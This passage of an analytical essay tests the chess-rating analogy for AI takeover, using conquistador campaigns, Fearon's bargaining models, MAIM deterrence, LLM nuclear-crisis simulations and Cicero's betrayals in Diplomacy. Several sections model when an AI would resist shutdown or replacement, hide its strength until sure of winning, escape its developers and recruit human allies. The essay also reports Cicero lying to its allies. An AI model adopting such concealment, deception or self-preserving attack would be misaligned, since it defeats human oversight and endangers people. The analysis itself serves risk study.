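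Some of the skill belongs to whole armies, not to their commanders. Reiter and Stam found that democracies' armies showed better leadership and initiative but no better logistics, military intelligence or technology. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, trace the advantage largely to human capital (a population's education and skills), good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and a Western cultural background. Human capital is probably the closest thing to intelligence in any of these studies, but it varies only within the human range and correlates with wealth, which also buys better weapons.

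### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few hundred Europeans conquered much larger societies in the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, used three of these campaigns in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

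| Leader | Europeans | Target | Help from circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | Aztec empire of several million people | Local allies, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Local allies, civil war, an epidemic |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships |

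Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had. With m at 1, he would have a deficit of 1,200 rating points and a 1 in 1,001 chance of winning. Even with m at one half, his chance would be 3%.

Cortés's men had steel, horses and gunpowder, but Kokotajlo doubts that these are enough to explain his victory. He thinks 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would not have taken over Mexico. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo suggests that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of such campaigns and their opponents had none. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at a meeting, much as Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage.

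The hard part for Cortés was turning 500 soldiers into a large army. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors on his side, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. With m at 1, the formula gives him a 21% to 72% chance of winning that battle.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror defeats one rival at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force that doubles with every victory grows a thousandfold in ten. If it has a 75% chance of winning each battle, it has a 6% chance of winning all ten, but if it has a 95% chance of winning each, that rises to 60%. On this model, a modest advantage can be enough to conquer an empire if victories keep bringing allies. The conqueror is most vulnerable at the beginning, as when Cortés came close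 to destruction fighting his way out of Tenochtitlan in 1520.

Critics reply that the local allies were fighting wars of their own and used the Spanish to weaken the Aztecs, and that after the conquest the Spanish governed largely through existing local elites. On this view, in Mexico a large coalition beat an unpopular empire. Kokotajlo can accept most of this, because the Spanish still ended up in charge of their former allies. But the criticism does mean that his cases offer little evidence that an AI could defeat humanity without human help.

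The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had much military superiority overseas. *Myths of military revolution* argues that the gunpowder armies and tactics of European wars were absent from expeditions overseas. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* attributes European expansion to disease in the Americas, deference to strong states in Asia and Africa, and control of the sea. The great land empires cared little about war and trade at sea, so Europeans dominated the sea by default. If so, Afonso succeeded partly because he wanted ports that mattered less to the empires than their land did.

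The other common reply is that smallpox, to which people in the Americas had no immunity, killed huge numbers of them. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard in the final battle. A rough calculation also supports his answer. With m at 1, losing 90% of its troops would lower an empire's rating by 400 points, only a third of the deficit that Cortés began with. But an epidemic that kills rulers and officers can do more harm than the loss of troops alone, because the survivors may be unable to organise. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war, so his success is the hardest to separate from luck.

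Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only successes. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar case from the same period, and then found Afonso. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there was no third empire of that size for the Spanish to fail against. But he found Afonso by looking for a successful conqueror. When asked about failures, he estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. The three successes also aren't independent if Pizarro copied Cortés.

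### Wars that never started

Historical records contain only the wars that people chose to fight. A weak state that expects to lose will often give in, so its defeat never appears in a list of wars. The weak states that do fight are more likely to have some advantage that troop counts don't measure, such as difficult terrain or a greater willingness to suffer.

Suppose there are 100 confrontations in which one side has ten times the other's forces. In 80 of them, the weaker side would have a 3% chance of winning a war, so it gives in. In the other 20, it has a 35% chance because of some hidden advantage, so it fights. The stronger side would win 65% of the wars that appear in the historical record. If all 100 confrontations had led to war, it would have won about 91%, as the formula predicts with m = 1. Estimating m from the recorded wars alone would give a value below 0.3.

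In Hirshleifer's example of this, two sides fight over a prize worth 400 to one of them and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The side that values the prize less does best by committing nothing and keeping a share of about 7%. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that the same model can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Selection can also make superiority look more decisive than it is. A strong state may attack only opponents it is confident of beating, so its record will be better than if it had also fought the difficult ones. Without knowing which confrontations ended peacefully and why, we can't tell which bias is larger.

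Conflicts with an AI might involve more selection than most wars. One of titotal's readers expected a capable AI to hide until it was sure of winning. If it did so and judged its chances well, it would win most of the conflicts that took place, even if it would have lost most of the ones it avoided.

### Putting intelligence into the formula

None of these datasets includes a side that was much more intelligent than its opponent. The simplest way to add intelligence to the ratio form is to treat it as a multiplier. If every unit of the AI's resources does as much as q units of its opponent's, then

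D = 400 × m × log10(q × x/y)

The table gives the value of q that an AI would need if it started with a thousandth of humanity's resources.

| Exponent m | Multiplier for a 50% chance | Multiplier for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 9.8 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9,950 |

The battles and unequal wars suggest, before any correction for selection, that m is near one half. If so, an AI with enough of an advantage to be an equal opponent would still need a much larger one to be nearly certain of victory. This counts against the premise that a large gap in ability makes a real conflict as predictable as a chess game. Luck, terrain and confusion seem to make results vary much more in war than in chess.

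Proponents can object that a low m may partly reflect the mistakes of human armies. An AI that made fewer mistakes and coordinated its forces perfectly could remove some of the randomness on its own side, but not the randomness that comes from its opponent or the weather. They can also say that a fixed multiplier misses how intelligence might work. In Lanchester's example, the commander of 800 soldiers changed the result by fighting the enemy's halves separately, and he would have lost to an enemy that stayed together. The Leela bots that played with missing pieces likewise owed much of their success to exploiting human mistakes.

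The formula also treats resources as fixed, but Cortés increased his more than a hundredfold. Kokotajlo expects an AI to do something similar by advising a human faction, helping it win, and gradually becoming its real ruler. He suggests that greater intelligence could replace the experience that helped the conquistadors. This is the most uncertain step in the comparison, because experience of earlier conquests is a different advantage from intelligence, and the conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered.

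An AI following this plan would also need people who preferred it to their existing rivals. About 98% of Cortés's army were local allies, and without them he would have attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 soldiers.

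## Opponents who refuse to play, bargain or combine

Chess ratings are calculated only from games that took place. They do not measure how players would do if, like parties to real conflicts, they could decline a game, agree on the result beforehand or team up against a stronger opponent.

A party's outside option is what it gets if it declines to take part in a contest. If a grandmaster offers to play an amateur for $100, the amateur can walk away and keep his money, so the rating gap costs him nothing. Refusal doesn't help when the stronger side can impose the contest. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, and the Soviet Union invaded.

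Refusal also fails when the weaker side depends on the stronger. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. If Iraq had come to dominate the oil market, Americans would have had to pay its prices because they relied on oil, even though Iraq would not have invaded the United States.

People who can do without an AI can refuse its offers, but a hospital that can no longer run without one has only poor alternatives if it refuses. Dependence can also work in people's favour. If a rogue AI needs people for electricity and servers, as titotal suggests, their refusal to cooperate would hurt it.

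### The bargaining range

War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the result they expect. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses a simple model to explain why they sometimes don't.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Now suppose an agreement gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers the agreement if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means that x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division with

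p − a < x < p + b

to fighting. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 is better for both.

If p is 0.95 and each side's costs are 0.1, the range runs from 0.85 to 1.05. A can't get more than the whole prize, so its share will be between 0.85 and 1. Fighting is worth −0.05 to B, so B would do better to hand over everything. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it will ask for the whole prize and get it without a battle.

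The table keeps the costs at 0.1 and assumes that wars have no draws.

| Rating gap | A's chance of winning a war | Smallest share A will accept | Largest share B will give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 200 | 76% | 66% | 86% |
| 400 | 91% | 81% | 100% |
| 512 | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| 800 | 99% | 89% | 100% |

B will give up everything once the gap reaches about 382 points, and a wider gap doesn't increase what A can demand. The threshold depends on b, the harm B would suffer by fighting. If b were only 0.01, B could insist on 4% of the prize against an opponent with a 95% chance of winning.

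Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes. If people thought an AI's demands would kill them all, they would lose nothing by fighting, and a 5% chance of survival would be better than none. If the AI demanded something they could live without, they might concede it. Whether superiority leads to concessions or war therefore depends partly on what the stronger side wants.

### Why bargaining fails

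Fearon's model implies that some agreement is always better for both sides than war. He gives three reasons why the two sides may still fail to reach one: private information, promises they cannot trust, and prizes they cannot divide. He finds the last of these the least convincing.

Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both people in the $100 example are sure they will win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give them both that much. In general, if A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, they cannot agree when

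p + r > 1 + a + b

With costs of 0.1 each, this happens when the two estimates add up to more than 1.2. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to nearly 1.5. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its army had improved. It could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims and its plans would have been less likely to work if it revealed them.

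Fearon proves that, in his model, announcements B can make at no expense don't change the risk of war. Whether weak or strong, B would say whatever made A demand the least, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is expensive, but it can also make war more likely.

The two sides can even agree about who would win and still fight, if A doesn't know how much B minds the costs. Suppose A's own cost is 0.1 and B's could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely. If A demands p + z, B fights whenever its cost is below z, which has a probability of z/0.4. A's average result is

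(z/0.4) × (p − 0.1) + (1 − z/0.4) × (p + z)

This is highest when z is 0.15, unless that would take A's demand above the whole prize.

| A's chance of winning a war | A's best demand | Chance that B fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% of the prize | 37.5% |
| 95% | The whole prize | 12.5% |

Greater superiority makes war less likely here, but only because B more often gives up everything. A capable AI that hid its strength to avoid being shut down would get no such concessions. People might refuse demands they would have accepted if they had known how strong it was.

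Bargaining can also fail when both sides know everything relevant but can't trust each other's promises. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If A wins with probability p₁ when it attacks first and p₂ when B does, no agreement will last when

p₁ − p₂ > a + b

With costs of 0.1 each, attacking first would have to improve A's chances by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been enough to start a war by themselves. More often, they leave fewer workable agreements and make other disputes harder to settle.

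### Fighting before the gap grows

A shift in power creates a more common problem of trust. Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, and each year's delay reduces the value of a payoff by a tenth, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. Fighting a war reduces each side's payoff by 1. A has an even chance of winning a war this year but will have a 95% chance from next year on.

By next year, fighting will be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 to B, so A will be able to take everything. The most A can offer B to keep the peace now is all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B, so B attacks. It would attack even if its present chance of winning were only slightly above 20%.

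Fearon gives a general condition for cases where B would still keep part of the prize after the shift. If A's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ and a year's delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, B attacks when

δ × p₂ − p₁ > b × (1 − δ)²

In the example, δ is 0.9, so the formula multiplies the cost of war by only 0.01. A large enough shift can therefore make war worthwhile even when that cost is very high.

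B attacks because it would otherwise have to accept a much worse peace, not because it expects A to attack later. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. Similarly, the Finns refused to give up their islands because they expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

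A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

This reasoning applies to people who expect an AI to keep improving, and to governments that expect a rival country's AI to overtake theirs. It can also apply to an AI that expects its developers to replace it with a stronger model. Such an AI's position is getting worse, so it may act before it is sure of winning.

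### Prizes that are hard to divide

The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War was a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Two princes couldn't both be king at the same time. Fearon points out that they could in principle have taken turns, but this would have broken so many conventions that nobody seems to have suggested it.

States can also make up the difference with money, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Another solution is a lottery, which Mafia bosses have used to share out construction contracts. If A would win a war 95% of the time, a lottery that gives A a 95% chance of the prize offers both sides the same prospects as war without the losses from fighting.

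Powell (2006) argues that even when the prize cannot be divided, some agreements, such as holding a lottery for it, are better than war. But without someone to enforce the result, the loser of the lottery might still fight. The problem is again that neither side can trust the other's promise.

### Making victory worthless

A side that can't win may still be able to inflict losses that outweigh what its opponent gains by winning. In Fearon's model, where the prize is worth 1 and A wins with probability p, A gains nothing by fighting if its expected losses are greater than p. Suppose A would win a war 95% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that some of B's nuclear missiles survive and destroy cities that A values at 100 times the prize. The expected loss from retaliation is 1, so an attack is worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 to A. The attack would be worthwhile only if A reduced that 1% or cared less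 about its cities. In chess, the loser cannot damage anything the winner owns outside the game.

For this kind of deterrence to work, the stronger side must value something that the weaker side can reach. It must also believe that the weaker side would retaliate even when doing so could no longer save it. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that credible threats depend on showing resolve and limiting one's own later choices. An AI with copies in many countries might not care about any particular city. It might still need data centres and power stations, but people could not threaten those without doing themselves great harm.

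### Sabotaging AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to states that are competing to build a superintelligence. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Their possible responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. Each state should hold back because it knows that the others will act.

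The proposal is a limited form of preventive war, because a state that expects to fall behind attacks the source of its rival's future strength. Unlike nuclear retaliation, most of the threatened attacks would stop the project rather than punish the country behind it, an approach strategists call deterrence by denial.

Critics doubt that states could tell when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AIs are doing AI research without human help, which he expects would take months to produce a superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that others think superintelligence could arrive too fast for rivals to respond. Automation also increases gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies would know even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has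 an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find each other's progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that threats of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Another objection is that sabotage would only delay a project, because developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck machinery, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. According to MIRI's critique, in the war games its author has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's projects and both keep making progress, but more slowly.

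Equal sabotage can even lengthen the leader's advantage. If one project is 12 months from completion and its rival is 18, and attacks cut the speed of both by a quarter, they will need 16 and 24 months, so the lead grows from six months to eight. The extra time could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or make the systems safer.

If the threat of delay is not enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, its rivals may also have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence because it could discourage a race, but warns that deterrence could become very unstable. If projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a state might not know who had attacked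 it or might be unable to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would passively let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. MIRI agrees that states are unlikely to stay passive, but prefers to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them into large data centres, because rivals could monitor these activities more easily. An earlier line would, however, delay some of AI's benefits.

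### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Experiments with language models give some evidence about how AI systems bargain under threat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

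No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response and after 18% of those that involved using nuclear weapons. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, models in every game reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted.

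| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

Claude and GPT-5.2 each won three games against the other, which would imply a rating gap of zero. But Claude won all three games without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won all three with one, so the overall score would have been a poor predictor of either kind of game.

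Superior weapons helped only when the other side had to take their possible use into account. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal, because its opponents had learned that it would not use those weapons. In games with a deadline, it escalated suddenly after its opponents had come to expect restraint.

Payne can't completely separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because there were only twenty-one games and the deadlines came with different scenarios. The simulation also declared a winner in every game, including some that ended with nuclear strikes. That may have removed much of what deters real leaders, who would have to live with the damage. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.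 In either case, two such systems could fail to reach an agreement that would be better for both.

### Combining against the leader

Two-player ratings also leave out alliances. Suppose a leader has three units of force and two rivals have two each. The table uses a contest success function with an exponent of 2, so each side's chance of winning is its squared force divided by the sum of every side's squared force.

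| Contest | Forces | Leader's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader against one rival | 3 against 2 | 69% |
| Leader against both rivals | 3 against 4 | 36% |
| Leader and one rival against the other | 5 against 2 | 86% |

The leader is 141 rating points ahead of each rival but more likely to lose than win against the two together. Skill may not add up as neatly as soldiers do. Many grandmasters consulting on one move are still limited to the best move any of them can find and recognise, so a coalition against a cleverer opponent may gain more from pooling its resources than from thinking together.

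The leader can also try to split the coalition. If the rivals plan to share a victory equally, each can expect 32% of the prize. If the leader instead allies with one rival and offers it 40% of whatever the two of them win, that rival can expect 34%, and the leader can expect 52% instead of 36%. The other rival's chance falls to 14%, so it has good reason to make a better offer. The bidding could go on indefinitely, and the winning bidder might still break its promise.

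The board game Diplomacy is about such deals. Seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn they negotiate, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no rule forces them to keep their agreements. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program that combined a language model with a strategic planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero's performance as human-level.

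In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much Cicero's success depended on its negotiating. They ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, with more than 200 hours of human play, and separated the tactical content of the messages from the rest. Cicero consistently outplayed people, mainly because it chose better moves, but it was poor at deception and persuasion.

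However, *AI Deception* (2023) reports that Cicero betrayed its allies when they were no longer useful for winning, although Meta had tried to train it to be honest. In one game, it played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. Another time, after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero was much better at planning, which a well-timed betrayal requires, than at persuading other players to join bad alliances.

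Expert players have also learned from these programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus, another Meta program, which played a version of Diplomacy without messages. The program once entered Austria's home territory early in a game, which experienced players would often treat as an act of war. One professional couldn't match its calculations, but he has since adopted some of its ideas, somewhat hesitantly, and now looks for alliances that let him reach safe parts of the board early.

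Later research has moved from specialised programs to general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* presents software that lets any such model play the full game, and suggests that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and models negotiate and which tactics are associated with success.

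A high average score in Diplomacy doesn't show how a program would do if the other six players knew from the start that it was the strongest and likely to betray them. They could agree to attack it first. But each would have a reason to let the others do the fighting, and the program could offer any of them a better deal.

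## When an advantage is decisive

A program that plays Diplomacy better than each of its six rivals can still lose if all six ally against it. Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would hold even against everyone else combined. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The last premise of the argument from chess, that victory would be decisive, requires an advantage of this size. A high chance of winning is not enough, because an army that wins a battle can still lose the war, and even winning the war may not give it lasting control of the country.

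Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wiped out humanity and destroyed itself in the process would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

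Bostrom also separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, prefers to combine them. The holder must be able to stop all its rivals from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. Under this definition, a bioweapon that would kill 99% of people might be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy that would never release it. This is convenient for judging a particular government, but when nobody knows an AI's motives, it is clearer to ask separately what the AI could do and whether it would try.

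### A monopoly and an occupation

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped the country could use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept a world government or international control of atomic energy (Perkins 1994). The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, because other countries could outvote the communist ones at the United Nations.

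Some senior American officers wanted to attack while the Soviet Union still had no practical way to strike back. According to Pimpale, the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected to the number of deaths, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Such a war might not have given the United States control of the world. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and army to Germany. Even after winning, the United States would have had to stop every later attempt to build a bomb. Shulman (2011) thinks that maintaining the monopoly would have taken a great deal of resources and many lives. So the United States might have been a strong favourite in a war in 1946 without having a decisive strategic advantage.

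The war in Afghanistan shows that winning battles is different from governing a country. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months, and American forces won nearly all the major battles of the next 20 years. The Taliban retook the country in 2021 as American forces left.

Keeping control is like playing a new round every year. A ruler with a 90% chance of staying in power each year has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. For a 95% chance of lasting 20 years, the risk of losing power must be no more than about 1 in 390 each year.

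Invaders usually need the people they conquer to work, pay taxes and obey. An AI might not need this for long. Once it could run its own power stations and factories, it could kill or confine everyone and would not have to govern them. Until then, it would depend on human cooperation, so it could win every confrontation without gaining lasting control.

### Five steps at 90%

Suppose that to take over the world an AI must escape its developers' control, get money and computers, recruit human helpers, build a weapon and use it successfully. If it has a 90% chance at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

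0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

A lead of 382 rating points at each step shrinks to 64 points overall. A 59% chance of losing everything would still be alarming, but defeat would be far from certain.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns against this kind of calculation. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best an even chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. By winning the early stages, Trump had shown that he was probably stronger than Silver had assumed.

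Multiplying the chances is correct if each one assumes success at the earlier steps. Estimating those chances is hard, and so is knowing whether every step is necessary. The table shows how much the answer can change.

| Assumption | Chance of taking over |
| --- | --- |
| Five independent steps at 90% | 59% |
| The AI is either strong or weak, with an average of 90% per step | 81% |
| Two independent routes, each with five steps at 90% | 83% |
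| One independent retry at each step | 95% |

The second row assumes an 80% chance that the AI is strong and passes every step, and a 20% chance that it is weak and passes each step half the time. An observer who sees it pass four steps should give it a 99% chance of passing the fifth. The last row assumes that failing does no damage, which is unlikely if people notice the attempt and shut the AI down.

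Proponents mainly argue that AIs could gain a decisive advantage in several ways. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four and stresses that they can combine. For example, people might gradually hand over much of the economy to AIs, which could then find a way to become far more powerful. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and that people would have to follow a narrow course to avoid it.

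But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that long lists of routes can mislead as much as long lists of steps. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that every route requires the AI to stay hidden, that it has a 20% chance of staying hidden, and that each route works half the time if it does. Each route still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%.

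### When an agent would try

An agent may attack without a decisive strategic advantage, or have one and never use it. Let victory be worth 1 to the agent, the status quo s and defeat f, and let p be its chance of winning. An attempt is worth p + (1 − p)f on average, so the agent prefers to try when

p + (1 − p)f > s

Rearranging gives

p > (s − f)/(1 − f)

An AI whose developers let it pursue most of its goals might have an s of 0.9, while one that expects its developers to delete it soon might have an s of 0.05. If defeat is worth nothing to either, the first attacks only when its chance of winning is above 90%. The second has so little to lose that it attacks whenever its chance is above 5%, which corresponds to being 512 rating points weaker than its opponent.

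| AI's situation | s | f | Attacks if p is above | Rating gap at that chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contented | 0.9 | 0 | 90% | 382 points ahead |
| Facing deletion | 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 512 points behind |
| Facing deletion, and strongly averse to failure | 0.05 | −1 | 52.5% | 17 points ahead |

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls the ability to cause a catastrophe a major strategic advantage. An AI could have this advantage without being able to take over the world. If it attacked too early, it might kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose. Sotala adds that an AI might only want more independence, or protection from other AIs.

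The risk of a future shutdown can also lower s. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold that depends on this risk, the losses from confrontation and how much the AI cares about the future. It finds that a 1% chance of shutdown at each step gives a far-sighted AI a strong reason to remove the threat.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI gets one unit of value per step and counts each step as worth 99% of the one before. A future with no threat of shutdown is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units to it. With a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, that falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If victory would remove the risk and defeat is worth nothing, s is about 0.5 and the AI attacks when its chance of winning is above 50%. For a short-sighted AI that counts each step as worth half the one before, the same risk would reduce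 the value of the future by only 1%, so it would wait for a 99% chance of winning.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs so that they have something to lose. It imagines an AI that only wants to make paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values every additional dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The paper therefore suggests training AIs to value w dollars at

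u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Under this formula, extra money soon adds almost nothing, and even the whole universe is worth only 1. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires about $394, or roughly ten cents a day. A deal of this kind is possible whenever the AI considers payment more likely than victory. It would therefore fail with an AI that was almost certain to win, but it could help with weaker ones. It also depends on training an AI to have this attitude to money when its developers have failed to give it the goals they intended.

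The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists five things that affect an AI's decision in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Three of them correspond to p, s and f. The others are how much the AI wants what it would gain and how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way. Together these determine the value of victory, v, which may be less than 1. The threshold is then

p > (s − f)/(v − f)

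If v is less than s, the AI won't attack even if it is certain to win. In Carlsmith's example, someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but not if the only way to take it was to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland.

Carlsmith argues that the usual argument for expecting AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it can win easily in many ways. Such an AI could choose a route that did little damage and avoided whatever it had learned not to do. It is much less clear that trying would be rational for an AI that might fail or that had only a few routes.

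A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is less worried about violent takeover. People seldom share all of each other's values, yet they try to seize power violently much less often than we would expect if different values were enough to make them do so. The commenter adds that as takeover becomes easier, its advantages over a compromise may shrink. However, the comparison with people is limited because nobody today could take over the world without many other people's help.

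### Better minds

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be so far ahead that these thresholds hardly matter. They argue that intelligence produces the other advantages, even for an AI that starts with few resources.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do scientific and engineering work would not need every possible advantage over people to outperform them. Faster thinking or better mathematical ability might be enough by itself. Developers can also improve an AI's design deliberately, which they cannot do with a human brain.

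Yudkowsky answers the objection about slow experiments in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin* by arguing that a smarter mind can learn from less evidence than people need. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one possibility from a million. This makes it plausible that an AI would need far fewer experiments, but it doesn't make the necessary ones run faster. It also doesn't answer the objection, from Reason's review of the 2025 book, that understanding the world and acting on it are separate abilities.

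### Or simply more of them

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes for the sake of argument that AIs with human-level skills coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers whether they would succeed.

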